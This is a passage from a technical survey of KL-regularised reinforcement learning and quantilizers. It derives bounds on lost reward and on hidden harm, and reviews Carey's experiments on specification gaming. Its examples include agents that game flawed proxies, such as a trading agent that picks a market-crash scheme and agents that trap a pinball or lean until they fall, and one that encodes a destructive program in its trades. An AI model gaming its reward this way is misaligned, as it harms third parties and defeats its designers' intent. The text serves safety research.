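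In one example, an agent receives a reward of 1 for correctly entering a lock's full 20-digit code. The lock is deterministic, so entering digits one at a time is equivalent to choosing among 10^20 codes. With a uniform base policy, the agent opens the lock 98% of the time at τ = 0.02 and about 1% of the time at τ = 0.024. If each correct digit earned a reward of 0.05 instead, the agent would get 58% of the digits right at the lower temperature and 47% at the higher one. The total reward available is the same in both versions, but when it all comes at the end, a small rise in temperature takes the agent from almost always succeeding to almost always failing.

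The bound for both versions is 20 × ln 10 × τ, or 46τ. If only the full code is rewarded, the worst-case formula for a single decision gives a maximum loss of 41.3τ, or 90% of the bound, whatever the size of the reward. If the 20 digits are rewarded separately, the total loss is at most 22τ. The factor H is therefore unavoidable in general, and the bound is closest to the actual loss when every step has to go right.

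Liu restates a known result that a policy's shortfall in penalised score is τ times its discounted divergence from π_τ. The exact formula for the gap in a single decision therefore also holds over many steps, with D in place of the KL divergence. The bound keeps only the formula's first term, τD(π*‖π₀), but at low temperatures the subtracted terms cancel nearly all of it. Müller and Cayci prove that for a fixed decision process, once τ is small enough, the gap falls exponentially in 1/τ, apart from a polynomial factor.

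### The factor 1 − γ

Müller and Cayci multiply both the discounted reward and the discounted penalty by 1 − γ, which turns them into averages per step. For a uniform base policy, their bound is therefore τ log|A|, which does not depend on the horizon. Liu keeps the totals and writes H for 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is Hτ log|A|. The two bounds differ only in units. In the example with ten actions, a total loss of 1 out of 100 is an average loss per step of 0.01 out of 1, and both bounds require τ ≤ 0.0043.

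The optimal policy is also the same in either convention, because multiplying the whole objective by a constant does not change which policy maximises it. But the formula for that policy changes: if Q-values include the factor 1 − γ, the exponent has to be Q/((1 − γ)τ). Dividing by τ alone at γ = 0.99 makes the policy too soft, with an effective temperature 100 times too high.

### Where the number of states enters

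The number of states does not appear in any of these bounds. The agent gives up at most τ log|A| of reward per decision and makes one decision per step, whether the world has ten states or infinitely many. States affect the bounds only through the base policy's coverage along the optimal route.

The number of states does appear if the designer regularises a distribution over whole policies. Imagine that the agent draws a complete rulebook at the start, with one fixed action for every state, and follows it throughout. There are |A|^|S| such rulebooks, where |S| is the number of states. Choosing one is a single decision, so with a uniform base distribution the coverage bound is

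τ log(|A|^|S|) = τ|S| log|A|.

With ten actions and 1,000 states, this bound is about 2,300τ, ten times the bound for a state-by-state penalty at γ = 0.99. With 20 states it is only 46τ, a fifth of the state-by-state bound. The penalty on rulebooks counts each state once, however often the agent returns to it, while the state-by-state penalty counts every visit. The two bounds are equal when |S| = 1/(1 − γ).

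Even for rulebooks, |S| is often an overestimate. A rulebook that differs from the optimal policy only in states that policy never reaches earns the same reward, so it is also optimal. If the optimal policy can reach only m states, at least a fraction |A|^−m of all rulebooks are optimal, and the bound falls to τm log|A|. But when the best action depends on how much time is left, the state must include the time left, which multiplies the number of states.

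A designer can also regularise a distribution over fixed sequences of actions. There are |A|^H sequences of length H, so the bound is τH log|A|, the same as for a state-by-state penalty. But this bound is on the loss relative to the best fixed sequence, rather than the best policy. Grill and colleagues note that such open-loop plans, which depend on time but not on the state, suit worlds without randomness. Suppose that at each step the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and earns 1 for naming it. A policy that looks at the coin earns H, while any fixed sequence earns H/2 on average. This loss of H/2 occurs at every temperature, including zero, and the bound does not include it.

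The number of states still affects how hard it is to find a good policy. Liu shows that learning one by sampling every action in every state takes more data when there are more states. Planning from one known state can avoid this. An algorithm by Grill and colleagues estimates a state's soft value to accuracy ε with a number of simulator calls that grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, whatever the number of states. Grill and colleagues know of no algorithm with a polynomial worst-case guarantee for the unregularised problem. However, their algorithm's shortcut applies only when ε is below τ(1 − √γ)/|A|. With ten actions, γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.0043, that threshold is about 0.000002. At realistic accuracies, a temperature low enough to guarantee a small reward gap therefore removes most of the planning advantage.

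### Reweighting whole trajectories

A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run. In a world without randomness, and without discounting, the soft policy produces each trajectory with probability

P₀(trajectory) exp((return − V(s₀))/τ),

where P₀ is its probability under the base policy, the return is its total reward, and s₀ is the starting state. This follows from multiplying the formula for π_τ along the trajectory. Each Q(s_t, a_t) is the reward at that step plus V(s_{t+1}), so all the soft values cancel except the one at the start. The trader choosing between two markets therefore has a single decision among whole trajectories. The base policy succeeds on 25.05% of them, and the one-step formula gives the same reward of 0.98.

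It is tempting to do the same when the world is random, that is, to sample runs from the base policy, weight each by exp(return/τ), and copy the actions in the weighted sample. But a run can have a high return because of good luck, and the weights cannot tell luck from good choices. Levine derives the equation that the resulting agent follows. With the temperature written out, it is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + τ log E[exp(V(s')/τ)].

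The soft Bellman equation uses the average of V(s') here. The new expression is never lower than that average, and at low temperatures it is close to the value of the best possible next state. Levine points out that an agent using this expression may take extreme risks for a small chance of a high reward.

Zhang gives the smallest possible example. The agent has only one action, and a fair coin then decides whether it receives 0 or 1, so every policy has a value of 1/2. Reweighting the trajectories at τ = 0.1 gives a value of 0.93 and a success probability of 99.995%, even though the agent cannot influence the coin.

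This does no harm when there is only one action. In Liu's "jackpot" problem, the agent chooses between a safe action and a gamble. The safe action leads to a reward of 1/4 per step forever. The gamble leads, one step later, to a reward of 1 per step forever with probability q, and otherwise to nothing. The base policy picks each action half the time. Here τ = 2, q = e^−10 (about 1 in 22,000) and γ = 0.975, so 1/(1 − γ) = 40.

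| | Soft Bellman equation | Reweighted trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the safe action | 9.75 | 9.75 |
| Value of the gamble | 0.002 | 19.0 |
| Chance of gambling | 0.8% | 99% |
| Expected reward actually received | 9.68 | 0.10 |

The right-hand column uses the discounted recursion in Liu's paper, which applies γ outside the logarithm. Weighting the runs directly by their discounted returns gives nearly the same result, a 98% chance of gambling.

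The value is inflated because trajectory reweighting maximises expected return minus τ times the KL divergence from P₀ over every distribution of trajectories, including those that no policy could bring about. Levine describes the agent as acting as if it could alter the dynamics in exchange for a penalty. In the jackpot problem, making the win certain, which the agent cannot actually do, would add log(1/q) = 10 nats to the divergence, a penalty of 20 units of reward at τ = 2. The prize is worth 40, so the gamble seems to be worth about 20, or 19 after two steps of discounting.

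An agent that maximises expected reward should gamble only if q is above about 26%. The reweighting agent prefers the gamble as soon as q exceeds roughly one in three million. Lowering the temperature makes this worse, because the agent then acts as if altering the dynamics carried a smaller penalty. As τ approaches zero, any possible jackpot is enough to make the agent gamble, and its loss approaches the full value of the safe action. So no bound proportional to τ can hold for trajectory reweighting in a random world.

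The reweighted policy is also very hard to estimate. Liu compares a world where the jackpot is impossible with one where q = exp(−H/(2τ)), for H/τ of at least 32. At 32, q is about one in nine million. The reweighting agent almost always plays safe in the first world and almost always gambles in the second. Any method that estimates its chance of gambling from fewer than about three million samples of each action in each state has an average error of at least 0.3 in one of the two worlds. The soft policy's chance of gambling differs by less than one in a million between the two worlds. In simulations with H/τ up to 20, eight samples of each action in each state were enough to bring the soft policy's error below 0.1. The reweighted policy's error stayed large until the number of samples was on the order of exp(H/(2τ)).

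The remedy is to let the agent choose its actions but hold the true transition probabilities fixed. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) explains that unrestricted inference assumes the next states will "conspire" to produce good outcomes, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the resulting optimism an artefact of the method. With the transitions fixed, their probabilities cancel from the KL divergence between trajectories, leaving only the divergence between action choices. Maximising over policies then gives the soft Bellman equation with an ordinary average over next states, and the bound of τD(π*‖π₀) holds again.

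Language models that only write text do not have this problem. The state is the text so far, and each new token extends it in exactly one way, so reweighting whole responses gives the same policy as solving the soft Bellman equation token by token. Zhang notes that this equivalence can fail when a model also uses tools with random outputs. For example, if an agent searches a changing website or runs a program that sometimes crashes, reweighting would favour calls that happened to go well. Zhang proposes training such agents with a separate update at each token, based on the expected reward when the earlier version of the model that collected the data completes the task. This leaves the behaviour of the tools unchanged. But the update makes the kind of choice shown in the last row of the two-market table, so a single update generally does not reach the KL-regularised optimum.

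## Quantilizers and the cap on harm

The bounds so far limit how much reward a soft optimiser gives up. Jessica Taylor, whose paper at MIRI introduced the stock-market example, designed the quantilizer to limit how much harm an optimiser can do. A quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of the base policy's distribution, so when q = 1 it is the base policy. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser that considers only actions the base policy might take.

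The top fraction seldom ends neatly between two actions, so an exact definition needs a rule for the action at the boundary. Let m be the lowest reward level that the base policy exceeds with probability at most q (for q = 1, the lowest reward of all). Let u be the base policy's total probability of scoring above m, and v its total probability of scoring exactly m. Then

π_q(a) = π₀(a)/q if r(a) > m,

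π_q(a) = (π₀(a)/q) × (q − u)/v if r(a) = m,

π_q(a) = 0 if r(a) < m.

Actions above the threshold receive u/q of the probability, and actions at the threshold share the rest in proportion to π₀. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) instead orders tied actions arbitrarily. This gives the same expected proxy reward and the same guarantee about harm, but the actual harm can differ if some tied actions are more harmful than others.

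For the trading agent at q = 0.1, the threshold is the $2 million profit from trading on news. The chance that the agent chooses the crash scheme rises tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, and the other 99.9% of the time it trades on news.

| q | Chance of the crash scheme | Expected profit | Reward gap | Expected cost to others | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the traders) | 0.01% | 1.30 | 3.70 | 0.02 | 1.28 |
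| 0.5 | 0.02% | 1.60 | 3.40 | 0.04 | 1.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.03% | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.07 | 1.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.2 | 1.80 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 2.03 | 2.97 | 2 | 0.03 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 2.30 | 2.70 | 20 | −17.7 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 5.00 | 0 | 200 | −195 |

True utility is highest at q = 0.3, but a designer who doesn't know the hidden cost could not find that value from profits alone. The expected cost is 0.02/q in every row, which equals the upper bound in Taylor's theorem.

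### The cost bound and its converse

The proof takes one line. The fraction (q − u)/v in the definition is never more than 1, so no action is more than 1/q times as likely under the quantilizer as under the base policy. For any cost function c that is never negative,

E_{π_q}[c] = Σ π_q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (π₀(a)/q) c(a) = E_{π₀}[c]/q.

The trading agent exactly reaches the limit on harm because its only harmful action is also its most profitable, so the quantilizer multiplies that action's probability by the full 1/q.

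The converse also holds. Suppose a policy π has an expected cost of at most 1/q times the base policy's for every non-negative cost function. If the cost function assigns 1 to an action a and 0 to every other action, the expected cost is the probability of a, so π(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q. This holds for every action, so the guarantee is equivalent to a density ratio of at most 1/q everywhere. It follows that π never takes an action to which the base policy gives zero probability.

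Among all policies with this guarantee, the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy reward. Each action has a cap of π₀(a)/q, and the best way to hand out a total probability of 1 is to fill the caps from the top of the ranking down. To prove it, take any other policy π that respects the caps. Both policies' probabilities add to one, so subtracting m from every reward leaves the difference between them unchanged:

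E_{π_q}[r] − E_π[r] = Σ (π_q(a) − π(a)) (r(a) − m).

Above the threshold, the quantilizer is at its cap, so both factors are at least zero. Below it, the quantilizer assigns zero probability, so both factors are at most zero. So no term in the sum is negative, and π cannot earn more reward than the quantilizer.

Together, these results imply that if the base policy's expected hidden cost is at most k, the quantilizer's expected true utility is at least its expected proxy reward minus k/q. Carey restates Taylor's argument that no other kind of policy has a better worst case. If a policy's highest density ratio relative to the base policy is 1/q, its expected hidden cost is k/q in the worst case, where all of the hidden cost falls on the action with that ratio. The q-quantilizer has the same worst-case hidden cost and at least as much expected proxy reward.

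This argument also explains why the agent has to randomise. Suppose an agent instead picks the single action with the highest weighted sum of proxy reward and resemblance to the demonstrations. If actions vary continuously, the base policy gives that exact action zero probability. A hidden cost there, however large, would add nothing to the base policy's expected cost, so trusting the base policy gives no protection against it. Carey notes that such agents can have unlimited losses even though they take the demonstrations into account.

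Two plausible variants of the quantilizer weaken or remove its protection. One samples from all actions whose reward is within a fixed distance of the best. For the trading agent, only the crash scheme is within $1 million of the best profit, so the agent would run it every time, 10,000 times as often as the traders do. The other variant discards the very top of the ranking as suspicious and samples, for example, between the 90th and 99th percentiles. In the trading example, this leaves only news trading. But sampling from 9% of the base distribution instead of 10% raises the worst-case factor from 10 to 11.1, and dropping the top actions lowers the expected proxy reward. This variant helps only if the designer has some reason to think that the harm is at the very top.

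The cap also applies to indirect harm. An old objection to satisficers is that building a maximiser and handing it the task may be a satisfactory plan. MIRI replies on Taylor's behalf that a quantilizer will avoid this plan if the base policy is very unlikely to choose it. The same holds for a medical system that could reduce cancer rates by increasing some other fatal illness. In both cases, the quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the base policy to choose the harmful plan.

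### The reward gap

Let p be the base policy's total probability of optimal actions. If p is at least q, the top fraction contains nothing but optimal actions, and the gap is zero. If p is below q, the quantilizer chooses an optimal action with probability p/q and loses at most the full range of rewards the rest of the time, so

R* − R(π_q) ≤ (1 − p/q)(r_max − r_min).

This bound is exact when every inferior action has the lowest reward. In the earlier example, where one of 1,000 actions has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0, a uniform base policy gives a gap of 0.99 at q = 0.1, 0.5 at q = 0.002 and zero at q = 0.001. If the base policy picks the good action 10% of the time, the gap is already zero at q = 0.1. As with the KL penalty, the number of actions affects the gap only through coverage.

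Removing the gap entirely requires a cost factor of at least 1/p. This holds for any method with the same guarantee, because a policy with a density ratio of at most 1/q can give the optimal actions a probability of at most p/q. To earn the full $5 million, the trading agent has to accept a factor of 10,000, which allows an expected cost of $20,000 to grow to as much as $200 million.

The base policy is often much more likely to take a near-optimal action than the best one. If it gives a total probability of at least q to actions within ε of the best, the gap between the quantilizer's expected reward and the best possible reward is at most ε. For the trading agent at q = 0.1, the range-based bound on this gap is just under 4. Counting news trading as near-optimal lowers the bound to 3, and the true gap is 2.997.

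The dial example from the single-decision case shows how the lost reward depends on the difficulty of the task. With one dial and a uniform base policy, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks a setting within 0.05 of the best one and loses 0.025 on average. With ten dials, where the reward depends on the dial furthest from its best setting, it loses 0.36 on average, which is not much less than the base policy's 0.45.

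### Small base costs and rare disasters

A limit of ten times the base policy's expected harm is useful only if that harm is small. If the base policy causes a disaster with probability δ, the quantilizer causes it with probability at most δ/q. If δ is one in a million and the designer will tolerate one in 10,000, then q must be at least 0.01. Once q is as low as δ, the bound reaches 1, and the quantilizer could cause the disaster every time if the actions that lead to it score highest.

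Rare disasters are hard to rule out by watching the base policy. If its true disaster rate is 3 in 10,000, observers who record 10,000 decisions still have about a 5% chance of seeing no disasters. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could raise that rate to 3 in 1,000, and one with q = 0.001 could raise it to 30%. The designer therefore needs more evidence about the base policy's rarest behaviour when selection is stronger.

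Large base costs can also go unnoticed if large benefits cancel them. Suppose half of all ordinary trades eventually do $100 million of good through long chains of consequences, the other half do $100 million of harm, and nobody can tell which is which. The traders do no harm on average. But if cost means harm relative to doing nothing, their expected cost is $50 million per trade, and the limit for q = 0.1 is $500 million, which is useless. A quantilizer whose proxy reward happened to favour the harmful trades could do $100 million of harm every time. MIRI lists this as a known weakness of the design. Taylor found that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

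### Hidden benefits

The proof of the cost bound fails if c can be negative, because multiplying a negative cost by 1/q makes it look better than it is. Carey analyses the case where the proxy reward omits benefits as well as harms. In his setting, true utility is the proxy reward plus a hidden reward, and the designer knows only that the hidden reward averages at least −k under the demonstrations.

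If the hidden reward can never exceed a ceiling c, a quantilizer still has a guarantee, but a weaker one:

true utility ≥ E_{π_q}[r] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

With k = 0.02 and no hidden benefits, the trading agent at q = 0.1 has a guaranteed utility of 1.80. If each action might also carry a hidden benefit of up to $1 million, the guarantee drops by 9, to −7.20. Harms may now go unnoticed in the traders' record because ordinary benefits have offset them, and the quantilizer can multiply those harms by ten without multiplying the benefits. Copying the traders still guarantees a utility of 1.28.

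When hidden rewards have no limit in either direction, only imitating the base policy keeps a guarantee. In the trading example, suppose holding the index fund has a hidden benefit of $3 million for the companies in it, while each trade on news does $7 million of hidden harm. Under the traders' policy, the benefit and harm nearly cancel on average. The quantilizer at q = 0.1 never holds the fund and nearly always trades on news, so it does almost $7 million of hidden harm per decision. Doubling both amounts would keep the traders' average close to zero but double the quantilizer's harm. Carey's proof applies the same construction to any policy that differs from the base policy, assigning a hidden harm to an action the policy takes more often than the base policy does and a hidden benefit to one it takes less often.

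The remaining case has unlimited hidden benefits but a known limit c on hidden losses. A maximiser is guaranteed at least the highest proxy reward minus c, and an imitator is guaranteed the base policy's proxy reward minus k. For the trader, these are 5 − c and 1.28, so maximising has the better guarantee if c is below 3.72. Carey's theorem is that every policy's worst case is below both figures, but he proves only that it is a weighted average of two quantities that these figures bound, so it cannot exceed the larger figure. That is enough for his conclusion that quantilizing never has a better guarantee here than the better of maximising and imitating.

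Which of these cases is realistic depends on the task. For a system with wide influence over the future, hidden effects could be enormous in either direction, so imitation is the better choice under the theory. Quantilizing makes more sense for a narrow task where people's ordinary behaviour has few important side effects and a moderate improvement on it would be enough.

### Carey's experiments

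Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with recorded human demonstrations and a proxy reward that differed from the true score. The quantilizers were neural networks that learned to copy only the demonstrations with the highest proxy reward. Carey compared them with networks that copied all the demonstrations and with reinforcement-learning agents that maximised the proxy.

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | What the maximiser did | Quantilizers compared with plain imitation |
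|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 3,835 | Forward lean at the ankle | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise similar |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers beat the maximisers on all three tasks. They clearly beat imitation on only one, so the abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is too strong. The theory also failed to predict where they would do well. Only Video Pinball meets the condition that hidden rewards never exceed zero, but the clear success over imitation was in Hopper, where people who leaned further forward also tended to score better.

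These results come from five training runs per method, and they test only an approximation of quantilizing. Carey defines an action in these tasks as a whole policy, but the quantilizers selected individual recordings, whose scores depend partly on luck when a game has random elements. A tenth of the pinball recordings is also only 38 games, and a network trained on so few may copy them badly. The experiments support the claim that maximising a flawed proxy goes wrong more strongly than the claim that quantilizing is the best alternative.

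### Is a quantilizer nearly a maximiser?

One objection is that a quantilizer is in effect a maximiser with limited output. Selecting the top fraction q uses log₂(1/q) bits of choice, which is 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and about 20 bits for q = one in a million. According to the objection, a quantilizer with q = 2^−n gets about as much proxy reward as a maximiser that can output only n bits, give or take a fixed number of bits. So if limiting an AI's output does not make it safe, quantilizing should not either.

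If strategies are random strings of instructions, any strategy with an n-bit description turns up with a probability of about 2^−n. A quantilizer with q slightly below 2^−n then does at least as well as the best n-bit strategy. Conversely, a pseudo-random generator can produce a fixed, numbered list of strategies drawn from the base distribution. A list of a few times 2^n entries will almost certainly include one from the top 2^−n of that distribution. A maximiser can specify that entry with slightly more than n bits, and so match the quantilizer.

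The first half depends on the base distribution. If the base is random motor commands, a household robot will nearly always twitch on the floor, so a quantilizer needs an extremely small q to do anything useful. With q that small, it could also select dangerous strategies with equally short descriptions. If the base is instead the behaviour of people who steer the robot by joystick and make coffee half the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 always makes coffee and uses only two bits of selection. A harmful strategy might take just 20 bits to describe and still have a probability far below 2^−20 under human behaviour.

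The second half of the objection compares only proxy reward. A maximiser that picks from a fixed list takes the same action every time, so its density ratio relative to the base policy can be very large even if the list is short. Drawing a fresh list of n actions from the base policy for each decision gives best-of-n, which makes no action more than n times as likely as it was under the base policy. The objection is right that a quantilizer is unsafe with a random base policy and a tiny q, but it doesn't refute the bound on harm for a base policy that people have reason to trust.

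### Repeated choices

The guarantee weakens quickly when an agent quantilizes one decision after another. At q = 0.1, each choice can be ten times as likely as under the base policy, so a sequence of ten independent choices can be 10¹⁰ times as likely. If the harm comes from the sequence as a whole, the expected harm can rise by the same factor. To keep the factor for the whole sequence at 10, the agent has to select very weakly at each step.

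| Number of choices | q per choice for a joint factor of 10 | Share of the base distribution discarded each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.79 | 21% |
| 100 | 0.977 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.9977 | 0.23% |

The bound is much better if costs add up over separate decisions. Each decision's expected cost is then at most 1/q times the base policy's, so the total expected cost is too, however many decisions there are.

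Assuming that costs are additive can be dangerous, though. Suppose an agent buys or sells one share each minute, and the base policy chooses each with probability one half. Unknown to the designers, another computer records each purchase as 0 and each sale as 1, and after a million minutes it runs the result as a program. An agent could use its trades to write a destructive program. No single trade would be more than twice as likely as under the base policy, so under the additive assumption the expected cost could at most double, but the true factor is 2^1,000,000. An agent that quantilized each trade separately would have no reason to write the program, but the additive bound does not rule it out.

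The harms from separate steps may also not simply add up, because early choices change which situations come later. Suppose the base policy enters a risky state with probability 1% at each step and leaves it with probability 50%. In the long run it spends about 2% of its time there. If the proxy reward is higher in that state, a step-by-step quantilizer with q = 0.1 enters with probability 10% and then never leaves. It eventually spends all its time there, 51 times as much as the base policy, even though it never makes any single choice more than ten times as likely as the base policy does.

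### Quantilizing over whole plans

An agent can avoid this build-up by treating an entire plan as one action. It ranks the plans the base policy might produce by expected reward and samples from the top fraction q. For any non-negative cost, including one that depends on combinations of actions, the agent's expected cost is then at most 1/q times the base policy's, regardless of the plan's length. If the world is random, a plan has to be a rule for responding to events, because ranking finished runs by their results would favour lucky runs.

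Suppose the agent makes two choices, each a number between 0 and 1, and earns their sum. The base policy is uniform and q is 0.125. If the agent quantilizes each choice separately, both numbers are above 0.875, the average reward is 1.875, and the joint factor is 64. If it quantilizes over pairs, it samples from those that add up to at least 1.5, the average reward is 1.667, and the factor is 8. Quantilizing separately with a joint factor of 8 would earn an average of only 1.646, so quantilizing over pairs earns more under the same limit on harm.

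Over long tasks, this protection can remove most of the benefit of optimising. In a task with 100 independent choices, each with a good option that the base policy picks half the time, the base policy gets 50 right on average, and the top tenth of its plans get about 59 right. Quantilizing each choice at q = 0.1 would get all 100 right, but would make that sequence 2^100 times as likely as under the base policy. With 10,000 choices, the top tenth of plans gets only 50.9% right, because good and bad luck average out over many choices.

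Whole-plan quantilizing works better if the base policy sometimes gets the whole plan right. For the lock with a 20-digit code, a base policy that enters each digit correctly 90% of the time opens the lock on 12% of attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 over whole codes always opens it, because every code in the top 10% is correct. If the base policy chose digits at random, q would have to be 10^−20. Drawing one plan from the top fraction takes 1/q attempts on average, which is 10^20 in this case, so an agent that relied on sampling would never finish. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an encyclopaedia entry on a community forum, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

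### Quantilal policies

Vanessa Kosoy's quantilal policies are a middle course between quantilizing each step and quantilizing whole plans. They apply to Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, limits how often the agent visits each state compared with the base policy. Let

d_π(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t Pr(s_t = s)

be the discounted share of time that policy π spends in state s, and let d₀(s) be the same share for the base policy. The reward depends on the state. The hidden cost is assumed to work the same way, as an unknown non-negative penalty for each state, with the same discounting as the reward and an average of at most 1 under the base policy.

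A quantilal policy maximises the expected reward minus η times the expected penalty, on the assumption that the penalties are the worst ones possible. The number η sets how much the penalty matters. In the worst case, all of the penalty falls on the state that the agent visits most disproportionately, so the agent maximises

Σ d_π(s) r(s) − η max_s d_π(s)/d₀(s).

If the agent could choose any distribution over states, the solution would be an ordinary quantilizer. The trading agent can do this if each of its actions leads to a different state. With η = 0.02, the traders' true expected cost in millions, the solution is the quantilizer with q = 0.3. In longer problems, the transitions restrict which distributions an agent can produce, and the solution no longer has a simple description in terms of a top fraction.

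With geometric discounting, there is always a stationary quantilal policy, meaning one whose choice depends only on the current state. This is because the objective depends on a policy only through d_π, and averaging a history-dependent policy's choices over all its visits to each state gives a stationary policy that spends the same share of time in each state. Unlike ordinary optimal policies, quantilal policies may have to randomise, and they depend on the starting state, because it affects how often the base policy visits each of the others.

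Kosoy computes the policy exactly with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The unknowns are a guaranteed value v and, for each state and action, the discounted share of time φ(s,a) that the agent spends taking that action in that state. The program maximises v subject to these conditions:

- The shares are non-negative and add up to 1.
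- They respect the transitions. If μ(s') is the probability of starting in s', then Σ_a φ(s',a) = (1 − γ)μ(s') + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) φ(s,a), where the last sum runs over all states and actions.
- The agent spends no time in states that the base policy never visits.
- For every state s that the base policy does visit, v ≤ E[r] − η Σ_a φ(s,a)/d₀(s).

Dividing φ(s,a) by the total for state s gives the probability of each action there. If all the inputs are rational numbers, the computation takes time polynomial in the size of the problem, so finding a quantilal policy is not fundamentally harder than finding an optimal one. But the program needs known transition probabilities and a list of every state. That is feasible for a small planning problem but not for a language model, where every possible text is a separate state.

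In the risky-state example, a quantilal policy whose highest ratio is 10 spends at most about 20% of its time in the risky state, compared with 100% for the step-by-step quantilizer. Whether this protects against harmful combinations of actions depends on what the state records. If the state in the share-trading example contains only the current price, the penalty cannot represent a program written in a million trades, so the guarantee does not cover it. If it contains the full history of trades, the guarantee covers the program. The base policy then reaches each particular history so rarely that the limit on visits restricts the agent about as tightly as quantilizing over whole plans.

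## What closeness in KL divergence rules out

A quantilizer limits how many times more likely any action can be than under the base policy. A KL penalty or budget limits only the logarithm of that ratio averaged over the actions the agent chooses. A few actions can therefore become thousands of times more likely while adding little to the KL divergence, as long as the agent still chooses them rarely.

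### The probability of a bad event

Let B be the set of actions that cause some bad event. The base policy chooses from B with probability ε, and the soft policy with probability p. The part of the KL divergence that comes from actions in B is

Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)) = p log(p/ε) + p KL(π_B‖π₀,B),

where π_B and π₀,B are the two policies restricted to B and rescaled. The actions outside B contribute a similar expression with 1 − p and 1 − ε. The divergences between restricted policies are never negative, so dropping them gives

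p log(p/ε) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) ≤ KL(π‖π₀).

A policy that multiplies every probability in B by one factor and every probability outside B by another reaches this limit exactly, so no tighter limit on p follows from ε and the KL divergence alone.

The table applies the limit to an event with a base probability of one in a million. The last column shows the highest probability the event can have when the density ratio is capped at exp(budget). Any policy that satisfies this cap also stays within the KL budget, but a policy within the KL budget can far exceed the cap.

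| Budget (nats) | Highest probability under a KL budget | Highest probability under a density-ratio cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.00011% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.00027% |
| 10 | 76% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% |

With a KL budget of 1 nat, an event can become 95,000 times more likely. Making the event rarer under the base policy helps little. If its base probability is ε, the limit on its probability p under the new policy is at most (KL + log 2)/log(1/ε), and the limit falls only about as fast as that expression. To hold p to 1% with a budget of 1 nat, the base probability must be about 10^−46. With a density-ratio cap of e, a base probability of 0.37% would be enough.

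A budget of k nats also allows the agent to guarantee any event whose base probability is at least exp(−k). Cohen and colleagues gave their agent budgets of 10 and 20 nats for a whole conversation, which are enough to guarantee events with base probabilities of 1 in 22,000 and 1 in 485 million, respectively. Because those budgets cover the whole conversation, the limit also applies to events that depend on everything the agent does in it, not just one choice.

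### Expected cost and the square-root law

For costs that vary in size, the standard tool is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. It follows from the identity behind the KL-regularised optimum, by which no policy's penalised reward can exceed τ log Z. The identity holds for any function in place of the reward, and replacing r by a cost c and τ by 1/λ gives

E_π[c] ≤ (KL(π‖π₀) + log E_{π₀}[exp(λc)])/λ

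for every λ above zero. The most harmful policy within a KL budget is thus itself a soft optimiser, one that treats the cost as its reward.

The inequality is useful only if the average of exp(λc) is finite under the base policy. A cost is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if its upper and lower tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, in the sense that log E_{π₀}[exp(λ(c − c̄))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ, where c̄ is the average cost under the base policy. The increase in expected cost is then at most KL/λ + λσ²/2. This is lowest at λ = √(2KL)/σ, which gives

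E_π[c] − E_{π₀}[c] ≤ σ√(2KL(π‖π₀)).

A budget of 1 nat therefore allows an increase of 1.4σ, and 10 nats allow 4.5σ. If the cost is normally distributed under the base policy, a policy that shifts the whole distribution upwards reaches the limit exactly.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, applies this inequality to rewards, and Mroueh and Nitsure keep the result in a later version with the same title. Earlier experiments with language models had found that reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Mroueh shows that, for sub-Gaussian rewards, the rise cannot exceed σ√(2KL), whatever the training algorithm. If the tails are somewhat heavier (sub-gamma), the limit increases to σ√(2KL) + b KL, where b measures the extra weight. Mroueh suggests aiming for a base policy whose rewards have such tails, to make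 larger improvements possible. If a hidden cost also has such tails, the limit on harm rises too.

The ceiling on reward also gives a lower bound on the reward gap, which is useful to a designer if near-maximal reward is a warning sign. For a reward confined to an interval of width w, σ is at most w/2, so the improvement is at most w√(KL/2). *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) also uses this form of the bound. At τ = 1, the trading agent has a KL divergence of 0.13 nats from the traders, and its profits span $4 million. No policy with that divergence can earn over $1.02 million more than the traders, so the gap must be at least $2.67 million. The true gap is $3.45 million.

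The same formula is much weaker for rare disasters. The crash costs others $200 million, and w√(KL/2) allows the expected cost to rise by $51 million. The event bound is much tighter because it takes into account that the traders run the scheme only 0.01% of the time. With 0.13 nats, a policy can run the scheme at most 2.8% of the time, so the expected cost is at most $5.6 million.

Here σ has to account for the tail of the distribution. The ordinary standard deviation is too small, because a rare disaster contributes much less to it than to the tail. The standard deviation of the crash cost under the traders' policy is $2 million, which would give a maximum increase of about $1 million. A policy within the same budget can increase the cost by more than five times that.

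### Heavy-tailed costs

A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every λ above zero, its probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than exp(−λt). Power laws are a common example. When c is heavy-tailed, the average of exp(λc) is infinite for every λ above zero, so the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives no bound.

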